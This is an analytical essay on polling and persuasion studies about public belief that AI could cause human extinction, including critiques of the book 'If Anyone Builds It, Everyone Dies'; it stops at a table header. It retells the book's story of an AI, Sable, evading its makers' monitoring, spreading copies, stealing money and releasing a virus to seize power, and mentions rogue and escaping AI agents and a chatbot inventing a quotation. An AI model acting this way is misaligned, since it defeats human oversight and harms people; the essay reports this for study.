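In the June 2023 survey, an estimated 68% of Americans worried "only a little bit" or less in their daily lives about the negative effects of AI. The question covered all negative effects, including jobs and misinformation, so worry about extinction was presumably rarer. In Elsey and Moss's April poll, people had to pick the most likely cause of human extinction from a list. About 42% picked nuclear war and 4% picked AI, which ranked below asteroids.

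In 2023 the polling company YouGov asked the British public to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list. A list reminds people that AI is a possible answer. Between 31 July and 2 August 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults a similar question, but gave them three blank spaces to write down the things they thought most likely to cause human extinction in the next hundred years.

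| Cause of extinction | Written without a list, 2024 | Chosen from a list, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 58% | 38% |
| Nuclear war or weapons | 42% | 55% |
| Pandemics | 37% | 29% |
| Asteroids and other cosmic events | 25% | 20% |
| AI | 9% | 17% |

Nearly everyone filled in all three spaces, while people choosing from YouGov's list seem to have picked about two, so most causes should have higher percentages in the first column. Climate change, pandemics and asteroids do, but nuclear war doesn't, probably because many people wrote "war", which the researchers counted separately. That explanation doesn't apply to AI, whose share was lower by almost half. The Existential Risk Observatory, which asked a similar open question, got about 7% for AI in the United States and 11% in the Netherlands.

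Rethink Priorities suggests that people may not think of AI unprompted but find it plausible once somebody mentions it, or that they may think of it but leave it out for fear of looking silly. The second explanation would fit the organisers' belief that the risk is hard to talk about. The first seems simpler and also fits the low level of daily worry. Either way, about one in eleven is a much better estimate of how many Britons had extinction from AI in mind in 2024 than any figure from a poll that named it.

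### The polls of September 2026

By September 2026 the subject was widely discussed. A researcher had publicly left Anthropic over the danger of human extinction, and the heads of several AI companies were calling for slower development. Several pollsters surveyed Americans within about two weeks.

The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) describes a survey of 2,064 adults that the research firm Public First conducted for Politico between 13 and 15 September. In that survey, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% saw a moderate one, so 63% put the risk at moderate or higher. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival, though respondents worried much more about other people using AI to do harm.

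"Concerned" is ambiguous in such questions. Elsey and Moss complained in 2023 that it could mean thinking the outcome likely, thinking it would be terrible if it happened, or feeling anxious about it. Almost anyone could call themselves concerned about human extinction in the second sense.

Comparing answers to the same question over time is more useful. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of American liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023 that AI would end humanity. By 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%. Politics is a likelier explanation than a change in what people understand about AI, which would require liberals to have learned a great deal and conservatives nothing. By then, Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a ban on superintelligence, and President Trump had rejected calls for a slowdown. The division isn't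 complete, since 17% on each side in the Politico survey thought that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity.

The polls give less information about how people rank AI against other concerns. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* covers a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, in which 73% thought it more important to develop AI safely than to stay ahead of other countries, and 23% thought the reverse. Some 55% said slowing development would be good, and 13% said it would be bad. But people were choosing between two goals for AI policy, not ranking AI against the cost of living or health care. In the same poll, 69% said they had followed the news about AI companies calling for a slowdown, which shows a good deal of attention. But all these pollsters raised the subject themselves, so their polls don't show how many people would bring up the danger unasked.

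More people believed in the risk than supported strong action. Only 48% in the Politico survey wanted to pause AI development, so at least 15% of adults saw a moderate or greater risk to humanity and still didn't favour a pause. Most people in the poll behind CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) wanted to slow AI down without stopping it. That is reasonable for someone who expects large benefits and thinks a slower pace would be safe enough, but it is far from what Yudkowsky asked for in TIME. Some campaigners have concluded that they need a different message, and *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that talk of extinction won't build a public movement.

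## The 2024 argument poll: what happens when people are shown a reason

To find out whether a missing step keeps someone from accepting the extinction claim, a researcher has to supply the step and ask again. In 2024 Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, and Nathan Young tried a rough version of this. They had written up ten arguments for existential risk from AI and were curious whether the ones they found weakest would also fail to persuade the public. Grace reported the results in AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, where she calls the poll "small and scrappy" and says the early answers confused them both.

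The poll worked like this:

1. Participants estimated how likely it was that very advanced AI, if humanity developed it, would cause humanity to go extinct or be "substantially disempowered".
2. They read one of eleven short arguments, one of which was a control.
3. They said whether they understood the argument, what they thought of it, and how compelling it was on a scale from 1 to 5.
4. They estimated the probability again.

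About 570 Americans took part over four rounds, 500 of them in the main one. In that round, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% gave the same answer twice. Among people who read a genuine argument, the average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points. It isn't certain that the arguments raised people's estimates, because a gap as wide as 20% against 15% would turn up about 7% of the time if everyone who changed their answer had chosen the direction by tossing a coin.

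The 65% who didn't change their estimates could have had various reasons, such as already knowing the argument or being unable to follow it. Comparing the changes in estimates with people's answers about whether they understood the argument would test inferential distance more directly. Grace and Young published their data and invited others to analyse it more carefully.

The first round of the poll, which listed counterarguments under each argument, had a clearer result: 21 people lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 didn't change it. When Grace and Young removed the counterarguments, estimates rose overall. They didn't assign the two versions at random, so the difference could have another cause, but the counterarguments are the most likely one.

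One reader of the AI Impacts write-up found it embarrassing, as a human, that a few counterarguments could reverse the effect. The reversal may be reasonable. The average estimate in the poll was 24% and the median 11%, both well above Joseph Carlsmith's 5%. Someone who gives an estimate that high without having heard any objections has good reason to lower it after hearing some. The result also suggests that public agreement with the extinction claim is fragile, if a line or two of criticism can weaken it. The same reader suggested adding a reply to each counterargument, which might cancel the effect or reverse it again.

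### An argument about music

A control argument is an irrelevant argument that researchers show to some participants to measure how much answers change without a good reason. AI Impacts introduced its control in the same words as its other arguments, as an argument that advanced AI might threaten humanity, but the text argued only that AI might contribute substantially to music production.

People rated the argument about music production the third most compelling of the eleven. If the ratings measured how well an argument supports the extinction claim, it should have come last. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* suggested that it really is a good argument that AI will contribute to music production. Participants may have rated how well the text supported its own conclusion and ignored the introduction. In that case the public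 is less confused than it seems from the ranking, but the ratings are still useless for finding out which arguments support the extinction claim. The average ratings also all fell between 2 and 3, so people found the arguments about equally compelling.

The changes in probability made more sense. The music argument ranked third from the bottom at raising estimates, though two real arguments did worse. To measure what a reason adds, one would subtract the change among people who read about music from the change among people who read a real argument. But if Grace and Young divided 500 people evenly among eleven arguments, only about 45 read each one, and around 16 of those changed their answer. A few people who misremembered their first number could move an argument several places up or down the ranking.

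Some individual answers are hard to interpret. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then lowered their estimate from 26% to zero.

The way people entered their answers mattered too. Some typed a number, some moved a slider and some pressed a button for a range. Slider users changed their answers much more often, in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same spot twice. Button users gave much lower estimates before they had read anything. Young thinks the buttons for "less than 1%" and "1 to 5%" made low answers seem acceptable. Rethink Priorities had much the same problem in 2023 with a scale that used words.

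The buttons also make it hard to measure how far someone's answer moved. Grace treated each range as roughly its geometric mean, about 2% for the 1–5% button and 11% for the 5–25% button. Someone who moved from 4% to 6% would therefore count as having moved 9 points. An average change of 1.3 points is small compared with distortions of that size.

### Which arguments did best

The three arguments that most raised estimates all describe ordinary human activity getting out of control. The outlines below come from AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*.

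The argument from **catastrophic tools** is that AI is an existential risk because it will speed up the development of other technologies that could threaten humanity if developed, and will give more people access to them. A reader who has thought about engineered viruses can follow this without knowing how AI systems work. Grace and Young listed two objections: people may develop a terrible technology without using it, and technologies terrible enough to cause extinction may not be possible soon, even with AI's help.

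The argument from **human non-alignment** says that people who agree about what is good in today's world might want very different things if they had far more power. AI may give some people that power, and they may use it to create a future that almost everyone else would consider a catastrophe. The main objection is that this would count equally against anything that makes people more powerful. (The third successful argument was that AI will make events move too fast for people to control.)

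The argument from **powerful black boxes** did much worse. The argument is that engineers train AI systems without understanding their inner mechanisms, that such systems are more likely to do things nobody wanted, and that the results may be catastrophic if the systems are powerful. A counterargument is that people have long used and improved biological products without much understanding of how they work.

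Inferential distance seems to explain only part of this order. The black boxes argument depends on the unfamiliar step about training, while the most successful arguments rely mostly on things readers already believe. Arguments about AI as a rival species or a competing agent ranked in between. But two other arguments near the bottom, that AI will have large impacts and that it will intensify competition, require little technical background. Grace and Young had considered these two and the black boxes argument weak, and participants may simply have shared that judgment. With so few readers per argument, chance could also explain much of the order.

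The outlines are also too short to test what a patient explanation can do. The second premise of the argument closest to Carlsmith's is that humans won't work out how to give AI systems goals compatible with human welfare. Most sceptics would dispute this premise, but the outline states it, like the other steps, without giving any reason to believe it.

The argument from expert opinion did worst, although people who warn about AI use it constantly. Participants may have doubted that the experts reached their views independently, but commenters pointed out a simpler reason. Participants read that experts put the risk at, for example, 5%. Since half of participants' own estimates were 11% or higher, many learned that experts were less worried than they were, and it would be sensible for them to lower their estimates. (The published outline gives "0.4% to 5%", which would be even more reassuring.)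 One commenter suggested naming particular experts with more extreme views, such as Geoffrey Hinton, and including the sceptic Yann LeCun for comparison. Until somebody does that, the result is poor evidence that the public distrusts experts.

### Studies without a control

The Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to raise public awareness of existential risks, has reported an effect about five times as large as the one in the AI Impacts poll. It showed news articles and videos about AI to 500 Americans and Dutch people in ten surveys of 50. According to its *Paper Summary*, their average estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction in the next century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

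Part of the difference may be real, since a whole article or video can explain more than a few lines. But the Observatory used a pre-post design with no control group, so nobody knows how much answers would have risen after an irrelevant video. Participants in such a study answer the same question about extinction before and after watching a frightening video. Most will guess which answer the researchers want, and some will give it to be helpful, which psychologists call a demand effect. If one participant in five added 20 points for this reason, the average would rise by 4 points without anyone changing their mind.

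The Observatory also asked participants, before and after, to list three events that could cause human extinction. On average, 40% either added AI to their list or moved it up. This is partly a memory test, because anyone who has just watched a video about AI ending the world will think of AI when asked how the world might end. The scoring was one-sided as well. The Observatory counted a rise as an effect and treated a fall as "no effect", the same as no change. Suppose a video does nothing and 15% of people move up and 15% down by accident. Scored this way, the video raised awareness in 15% of viewers. (The 6.8-point rise in the average doesn't have this problem.)

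In the Existential Risk Observatory's follow-up study in April 2023, 350 Americans each read or watched one of seven items, again with no control group. Yudkowsky's essay in TIME raised the average estimate most, by 11 points, while another TIME article, by Barten and Yampolskiy, raised it by about 4. If readers had rejected Yudkowsky's extreme claim on sight, one would expect his essay to have had the smaller effect. The result also counts against the idea that an essay with missing steps must fail. However, only 50 people saw each item, and they were paid to read past the headline.

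Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, ran a pilot study with an even larger apparent effect. *Effective AI Outreach* reports that 100 participants spent an average of three minutes reading a short text and answering questions, and that 79% of them became more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI. Support for federal regulation rose in 80% of participants, according to the introduction and the detailed figures. The abstract gives 81%, which is probably a slip.

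The questions are a bigger problem. Wilson surveyed people only after the reading, asking whether it had affected their concern. They could answer "less concerned", "no change", or slightly, moderately or much "more concerned". Someone answering at random would have a 60% chance of counting as more concerned. Wilson scored the answers from −1 to 3, so random answers would average 1.

| What people read | Change in concern | Change in support for regulation |
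|---|---|---|
| A story about gradually losing control of AI | 1.88 | 2.04 |
| A summary of experts' concerns | 1.52 | 1.56 |
| An analogy with a child who must hire someone to run a company | 1.36 | 1.60 |
| An explanation of how AI pursues goals too literally | 1.24 | 1.60 |
| Random ticking, for comparison | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Some participants probably did become more concerned, but the scale can't distinguish a real change from politeness. Of the 100 participants, 20 were Wilson's friends and family, who had more reason than most to be polite.

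The expert summary did quite well here, though it did worse than every other argument in the AI Impacts poll. Readers learned from it that most AI researchers in a survey put the chance of human extinction or a similarly bad outcome at 5% or more. Someone who had put the chance at 11% could lower their estimate after reading this and still tick "slightly more concerned", because the experts had confirmed that the danger was worth worrying about. The two studies may therefore have produced different results only because they used different questions.

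Wilson had concluded from conversations with friends and family that scepticism about AI risk stems from "a lack of understanding of what the risks are". His study offers little support for this. Only the text on literal goals explained why a machine with no desires might resist being switched off, a step many newcomers lack, but it had the lowest score for concern. The differences between the four texts weren't statistically significant, as Wilson acknowledges, so the study doesn't refute him either.

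A randomised study gives better evidence that a written warning can have some effect. In *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, Johanna describes an experiment for her master's dissertation at Oxford. She assigned 1,200 Americans either to a control group or to read one of three articles about AI risk, which were frightening, hopeful or a mixture of the two. Among people who read the frightening article, 9% rated the existential risk "extremely high", compared with 2% in the control group, and only a third as many rated it "extremely low".

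Random assignment rules out initial differences between the groups, but it doesn't remove demand effects. Only people who have just read a frightening article about AI can guess what the researcher is interested in. A text like the one about music reduces this problem because its introduction gives everyone the same hint. Johanna also cautions that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses and had little time for the analysis.

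### How far one message usually moves people

The average shift of 1.3 points in the AI Impacts poll is the kind of small move in the intended direction that political scientists would expect. In *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022), Alexander Coppock analysed a large number of survey experiments on political subjects and found that people usually move a little towards the position a message argues for, and that people on opposite sides of an issue move by similar amounts. Someone who starts at 11% and moves by a point or two after reading a few lines is responding much as people do to a short argument about taxes.

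Campaigners sometimes fear that an extreme message will make sceptics more sceptical, which psychologists call a backfire effect. The best-known evidence is *When Corrections Fail* (2010), in which Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler found that some American conservatives believed more firmly that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction after reading a correction. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter then looked for the effect on 52 issues with more than 10,000 participants, and reported in *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019) that no correction had produced it. The robbery experiment on the discounting model also showed almost no sign of it.

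Many of the 15% who lowered their estimates in the AI Impacts poll could have missed their earlier spot on a slider or come down towards the experts' 5%, rather than reacting against the argument. Backfire seems too rare to be a good reason to keep quiet about extinction. A speaker can still lose the audience's trust or attention without making anyone more certain of the opposite view.

Opinion has changed much more over several years than it did in response to any of these messages. The Existential Risk Observatory has repeatedly asked Americans its open question about the causes of human extinction. Its *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports that 7% named AI in December 2022, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in 2026. The Observatory suspects that faster progress in AI and a summer of news about rogue AI systems caused the latest rise, but it can't separate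 these causes and doesn't consider the 34% very meaningful by itself. If it is right about the causes, events such as the escape of OpenAI's agents may have supplied some of the steps that arguments didn't.

### Whether conversation supplies the missing steps

Everyone who reads an article gets the same steps of the argument, regardless of which ones they are missing. In a conversation, the speaker can find out what the listener already believes and start from there. A commenter on the AI Impacts poll who knew the psychology of argumentation expected some back-and-forth to make a large difference. Language models have made this much easier to test, because one model can hold thousands of separate conversations.

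The strongest results come from research on conspiracy theories. Corrections usually have modest effects on such beliefs, and often none on committed believers. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand found that a conversation with an AI system reduced belief by 0.79 standard deviations in one experiment and 1.15 in another, which are unusually large effects. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) describes two experiments with 2,193 Americans that tried to find out why the conversations had this effect. Participants named a conspiracy theory they found credible and explained why they believed it. They rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100 before and after talking to the AI.

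The researchers then changed one feature of the conversation at a time. The AI remained about as persuasive when they told participants beforehand that it would try to change their minds, when they described the conversation as a debate, and when they halved the length of its replies. It also worked when they told it to inform people instead of persuading them. The effect weakened substantially only when they told the AI to persuade without facts or arguments, though the AI still said that the theory was false.

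Some participants had a control conversation about firefighters, the American medical system, or cats and dogs. The researchers needed this control group because they kept only people who rated their conspiracy theory at 50 or above. Some of those people will have given a slightly higher rating than they normally would, and would give a lower one the second time regardless of the conversation.

A single message from the AI worked about as well as a conversation. But the AI wrote each message after the participant had explained what they believed and why, so it could respond to that person's reasons. The author of a book or an open letter can't do this. The result supports the advice in Yudkowsky's 2007 essay to start from what the listener already accepts, and suggests that a speaker who listens carefully once may not need to keep the conversation going.

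Experiments on politics also suggest that facts matter, though less consistently. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had AI systems argue for candidates in American, Canadian and Polish elections. In Canada, the share of participants who said they would vote for Pierre Poilievre rose by 7.2 points after a conversation in his favour, but by only 2.5 points when the AI had to avoid facts and evidence. This restriction made no clear difference for his opponent, Mark Carney, or for how people said they would vote in Poland.

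*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that, across 91,000 conversations, each additional checkable claim was associated with an increase in persuasion of about 0.3 points. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the number of checkable claims also predicted which human persuaders did better. These are correlations, and a checkable claim may still be false. Lin and colleagues' AI systems moved voters towards opposing candidates, so facts can evidently help either side.

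Much of this may not apply to the extinction claim. People who believe a conspiracy theory usually understand it, and the AI can offer them evidence that contradicts it. A newcomer to AI risk may lack the concepts as well as the evidence, and no known fact settles whether future AI systems will escape human control. Costello and colleagues' results show that people will give up a belief when they hear good evidence against it, but not that they will accept a startling conclusion reached through five unfamiliar steps.

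Mikhail Samin's *We've automated x-risk-pilling people* (2025) describes a chatbot meant to convince people that AI poses an existential risk ("x-risk-pilling" is slang for this). Samin had discussed the risk with people from Uber drivers to parliamentary staff. He found that he could usually tell from their questions what information they were missing, and he wanted to automate supplying it. Users are asked to rate how helpful each reply was, from "not at all" to "completely changed my mind". When he announced the chatbot, 24 ratings had an average of 4.46 and a median of 5, apparently out of 10.

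These ratings are very weak evidence of whether the method works. Samin acknowledges that people who rate a reply may not be typical, and one of the zeros came from somebody who was already convinced. There was no control conversation and no estimate of the risk beforehand. A critic on the EA Forum also found that the chatbot had invented a statistic and a quotation, with links that didn't work. Samin replied that the site warns users about false links and that nearly all conversations are about the arguments, not surveys of experts. But users who lack the background to follow the argument are also poorly placed to notice an invented fact. Another commenter asked whether the same method could persuade people that vaccines are dangerous. Samin answered that the method's success depends on being right, but said he keeps the chatbot's instructions private in case someone adapts them to argue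 for something false.

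## If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: a book that states its conclusion in the title

Yudkowsky's essay in TIME had room for little more than its conclusion. Two and a half years later, *If anyone builds it, everyone dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) built up the argument at book length for readers who know nothing about AI, but still stated the conclusion in its title. The book was on the New York Times bestseller list by the time Yascha Mounk interviewed Soares for the online magazine Persuasion.

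The book's thesis has conditions that the title leaves out. "It" is a superintelligence, and the authors claim that everyone will die if anyone builds one with anything like today's techniques and understanding of AI. They don't claim to know when that might happen.

### How the book covers the distance

Before they hear any argument, many readers will object that nobody can predict the future. Yudkowsky and Soares answer this in the introduction by dividing predictions into "hard calls" and "easy calls". In a passage that Quirk, in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, picks out as one of the book's best, they observe that nobody knows which lottery numbers will come up, yet you can be very confident that your ticket will lose. Nobody can calculate where each molecule of an ice cube will go in hot water, but the ice will melt. They think the result of building superintelligence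 is also an easy call.

This is a fair reply to the view that an unpredictable future can't contain a predictable disaster. But people know the odds of a lottery and have often seen ice melt, while nobody has seen what a superintelligence does. Readers therefore still need a reason to believe that nearly every path leads to the same outcome.

The first part of the book gives the reasons, roughly in the order of the five steps of the extinction argument. It begins with why intelligence brings power. In one parable, gods compete by designing species, and the ape-god says its creatures will walk on the Moon. The redwood-god objects that it can't see where an ape's metabolism would make the rocket fuel. The next chapter, "Grown, Not Crafted", covers training, the step newcomers most often lack.

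Yudkowsky and Soares spend most effort on why a trained system would have the wrong aims, which they explain mainly by analogy with evolution. Natural selection in effect trained humans to spread their genes. It gave them hunger, a sex drive and a desire for status, which served that purpose well enough at the time. Modern humans have since invented contraception and calorie-free sweeteners, which satisfy some of these drives without serving the purpose. The authors then imagine Mink, a chatbot trained to keep people chatting, which later becomes superintelligent. In the simplest version, Mink cages humans and makes them chat all day. With one small complication, it prefers artificial chat partners, so it has no use for humans and kills them. With another, it prefers strings of nonsense that trigger its sense of a good chat more strongly than real chats do, much as opioids trigger pleasure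 in people.

In his broadly favourable *Book Review* on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander praises this part but asks whether it is the step that most people doubt. Rethink Priorities' 2023 survey gives some reason to think it isn't, since "not yet" was a much more common objection than "AI does only what people program it to do". Yudkowsky and Soares answer "not yet" with an image of companies climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings five times as much money as the last, except the top one, which kills everybody, and no one knows which rung that is.

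The middle of the book is a story about an AI called Sable. A new technique makes it much more intelligent when it runs on many chips at once, and its makers set it to work on hard mathematics. Sable learns to plan in ways that their monitoring misses, and gets its aims into the version the company sells to the public. Copies of that version steal cryptocurrency, rent computers and recruit lonely users. Sable then releases a virus that seems mild but causes cancers, so that governments give it enormous computing power to look for cures. Eventually it no longer needs people, and they die.

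A story like this answers a complaint on Krueger's list, that nobody has described concretely how the disaster would happen. It also gives readers more to disbelieve. Alexander thinks each twist lets them say it sounds crazy, and that the new technique conveniently produces the sudden jump in ability that the authors expect and most other experts don't. *The title is reasonable*, a LessWrong post defending the book, replies that the story relies only on technologies with some existing example, and that any honest picture of the future will sound wild. Both can be right, since a reader who has accepted the first part may find the story helpful, while one who hasn't may take it as confirmation that the whole idea came from a film.

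The final part proposes an international treaty to halt AI progress, with inspections of anyone who owns more than eight of the best chips of 2024, and military strikes on data centres as a last resort.

Each chapter also has supplementary pages online, which answer questions such as why an AI wouldn't keep people around as people keep horses. A reader who lacks one step of the argument can look it up there. Readers can also submit questions, which gives the authors some of the feedback that a printed book can't provide. But only someone who is already curious is likely to visit the site.

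### Why the authors did not soften it

In the supplementary page *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, Soares defends bluntness against people who would rather campaign on job losses or AI-assisted terrorism. He thinks hiding one's real worry is dishonest, and that audiences notice because arguments about an issue the speaker considers secondary tend to sound slightly off. He also thinks concealment is unnecessary, since politicians have responded well when he talked about superintelligence directly. He argues that measures against deepfakes or terrorists wouldn't stop anyone from building a superintelligence, and that there may not be time to spend many years on familiar problems before bringing up extinction.

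The last reason somewhat conflicts with Yudkowsky's 2007 advice to start from what the audience accepts. The book does follow that advice in its chapters, though not on its cover.

Soares's evidence is mostly personal. He describes a dinner where people who were worried about AI would say only that it might help Iran make nuclear material. An elected official replied that he was more afraid of superintelligence wiping everyone out, perhaps starting within three years. This suggests that people underestimate what some politicians are ready to discuss, but it doesn't show that blunt speech persuades anyone, because the official already held the view.

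The endorsements for the book are somewhat better evidence. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published before the book came out, Soares says he and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals. Five gave strong praise, one said they had no time, and one gave a qualified statement. That was Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had run the US Defense Department's AI centre. He doubted that AI was on course to cause extinction, but thought the authors' proposals deserved serious consideration. Soares acknowledges how selective the rest of the evidence is. Few of the celebrities they emailed without an introduction replied, and most elected officials and people who work in AI declined to comment.

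Soares also describes a disagreement with a friend who had helped draft SB 1047, a California bill that more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. Soares had advised the drafters to say much more plainly that AI could cause extinction. The legislature weakened the bill and passed it, but the governor vetoed it. The friend concluded that a slightly milder bill might have survived, while Soares concluded that the message had been too mild. His reasons were that politicians such as Ted Cruz talked about AI regulation as a burden on an ordinary industry, and that people who expect everyone to die look suspicious when they ask only for annual reports. He admits that the outcome fits both explanations.

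He defines courage as saying what one believes, and he accepts that an arrogant tone can cause a backlash. His reasons support naming extinction openly but not the certainty of the title, since someone who says "there is a serious chance that this will kill everyone" is also speaking openly. Critics within AI safety object mainly to the certainty.

### The case against the title from people who share the concern

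Buck Shlegeris, who works on ways to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control, wrote one of the more careful objections in *I enjoyed most of IABIED* (the initials of the book's title). He has a good deal of sympathy for the claim with its conditions attached, but says the authors also keep stating or implying it without them. He says they hardly discuss the extra premise this requires, which is that the result would be the same even if the world were very different by the time somebody built superintelligence. That might be decades away, and researchers might by then have years of experience with powerful AI systems that sometimes misbehave.

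He would have supported a weaker thesis, that it is unclear whether humanity will survive and that developers should have to show that the risk of extinction is extremely low. He still recommends the book to general readers because he knows of nothing half as good at explaining the basic case.

The objection most relevant to inferential distance comes from a commenter on *The title is reasonable*, who takes the authors to be claiming a probability above 98%. The commenter thinks this is very hard to defend on such an uncertain subject, while a claim of more than 20% would be much easier to defend and would justify many of the same actions. The commenter expects that "many people will rightfully bounce off their overconfident message". If the claim is stronger than the evidence supports, readers are right to reject it, and more explanation wouldn't and shouldn't change their minds. The blogger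 Zvi Mowshowitz, in a favourable *Book Review*, would just add "probably" before "dies".

The philosopher Will MacAskill worries that the message puts off potential allies. In the comments on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he puts the risk of an AI takeover at between 1% and 40%, "high, but not extremely high". The year before, he had tried to persuade someone rich enough to double all charitable funding for AI safety. This person took the risk very seriously, but thought that "AI safety" meant stopping AI development, which they considered a dumb idea that would never happen. MacAskill guesses that Yudkowsky's TIME essay was a large part of the reason. This is only one anecdote, and the person had rejected a remedy rather than the extinction claim. MacAskill is fairly agnostic about whether the authors' campaign does good overall.

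MacAskill's anecdote about a funder counts against one defence of the title. *The title is reasonable* suggests that an extreme wing can help a moderate one, because a politician who refuses to shut everything down may then agree to some serious coordination. The tuition experiment follows the same logic. But the funder mistook the moderates for the extremists and so rejected them.

On the book's website, the authors say they mean the title in the way that someone who sees a friend about to drink poison might shout, "Don't drink that! You'll die!" Nobody would correct the shout by mentioning that a brilliant doctor might save the friend. But the shout works because the friend already knows what poison does. Someone who sees the book in a shop doesn't yet believe that superhuman AI would be deadly, and can't tell whether the title is a figure of speech or a literal claim of certainty. People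 put off by the cover are also unlikely to see the explanation on the website.

A better defence is that the title begins with "If", which makes the claim conditional, so a reader can accept it and still put the overall risk quite low. Someone who agrees completely with the book's thesis, but thinks there is only a 15% chance that anyone will build superintelligence under those conditions, should put the chance of extinction by this route at 15%. Read this way, the title claims much less than it seems to, but it is unclear how many people do read it this way. If readers give less weight to messages that feel extreme, as the discounting model assumes, their response will depend on how extreme the title feels to them.

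*The title is reasonable* expresses about 60% confidence that everyone would die and 80% confidence that there would be a catastrophe beyond recovery. It also says that a title like "If anyone builds it, everyone loses", which more people in the field could have supported, would "maybe" have been better.

### What the reviewers objected to

Reviews can show what people object to once they know the argument, but not how many people the title drives away, because reviewers have already agreed to read the book.

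Some critics object to the tone. Shakeel Hashim, in Transformer's *Book Review*, accepts that AI developers must at some point stop until they know how to make advanced AI safe, and says the book should have been a wake-up call. But he found the writing "unbearably smug and self-satisfied", with fantasy-novel flourishes that made the authors seem less competent. He also thinks they described their remedies in the most shocking way possible. Military force implicitly backs every international agreement, he argues, so they didn't need to dwell on bombing data centres. Alexander had much the same complaint about the bombing. This is partly a matter of taste, and Shlegeris liked the prose. Hashim also disputes the argument, so his criticism isn't just dislike of the authors.

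Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* comes closest to rejecting the conclusion as absurd. The libertarian magazine's reviewer calls the thesis an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, and says that the authors offer "a daisy chain of thought experiments" instead. The reviewer also complains of unexamined premises, so even this review doesn't reject the thesis on sight. Demanding extraordinary evidence implies that the claim has a very low prior probability. The demand is fair if the prior is that low, but the slogan doesn't show how low it is. The complaint about thought experiments is stronger, since researchers can run real experiments on existing AI systems. Hashim says that a growing number of these support the authors' concerns, and that the book should have used far more of them.

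Alexander thinks people who dismiss the claim give such poor reasons because they assume it is false and only then look for an argument. They assume this because the claim isn't obviously true and, if it were true, it would change everything, which would be inconvenient. He admits to doing the same with warnings that falling sperm counts will soon make natural conception impossible. He also thinks the habit is often sensible. People were right to ignore the panic about overpopulation, for example, and governments that acted on it forcibly sterilised millions. But the habit also led people to wrongly dismiss a COVID pandemic as "speculative" while the virus was still mostly in China.

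If Alexander is right, the main obstacle is readers' usual rule of ignoring speculative disasters rather than inferential distance, and the book's examples of the gods and Mink won't remove it. These readers need a reason to make an exception for AI. He suggests that a more convincing book would spend less time on why AI is hard to align and more on why it differs from other speculative disasters, such as falling sperm counts. He doesn't have a conclusive argument for that difference himself.

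Most of the specialist criticism disputes particular premises. Clara Collier, who also worries about superintelligence, attacks several in *More Was Possible*, her hostile review for the magazine Asterisk. On her reading, the book's claim that humanity gets only one try at the real test depends on "fast takeoff", a sudden leap from below human ability to far above it. If progress is more gradual, people can learn from weaker systems before they face one that could defeat them. She says the book gives fast takeoff two sentences in the introduction and never defends it. Yudkowsky replied that his argument doesn't depend on it, and Collier disagrees. Soares had much the same dispute with Joseph Carlsmith in 2021.

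Collier also questions the inference from "grown, not crafted" to alien aims. Companies train current systems on human writing, which is full of human values, and when these systems misbehave, their motives are often familiar, like flattering users to keep them talking. She points out that Yudkowsky had reached the same conclusion in 2006, when he expected engineers to design AI by hand. If the conclusion stays the same however people build AI, the method can't be much of a reason for it. An author can have two good arguments for one conclusion, but a newcomer would want to know which one it mainly depends on.

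Other reviewers disputed different premises. Hashim wasn't convinced that an AI with different goals would exterminate people, since humans haven't exterminated monkeys. A reader replied that human activity endangers more than half of primate species, which suggests that a species can be in danger merely because it is in the way. Kraus (2025) states his objection in the title of his article for the national security site Lawfare, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*.

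Collier, Hashim and Shlegeris know the subject well, so inferential distance in the ordinary sense can't explain their disagreement with the book. Several of their complaints are about steps they know from elsewhere but couldn't find in it. Collier advises newcomers to read Yudkowsky's old blog posts instead, because they contain the real argument. The book is about 260 pages long, while the blog posts contain at least hundreds of thousands of words. Making the argument short enough for general readers meant leaving out some of the steps that informed sceptics most wanted to inspect.

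### The Harvard survey

On 11 March 2026 Soares presented the book at a public event at Harvard, and the audience answered the same questions before and after. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the results. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had collected beforehand, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

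The main question was how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven bands, from "under 5%" to "above 95%". About 180 people attended, and the researchers could match the before and after answers of 89. Using the midpoint of each band, the researchers found that the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median answer moved from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. Of the 89 people, 29 moved up, 6 moved down and 54 did not move.

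| How much they had heard before | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
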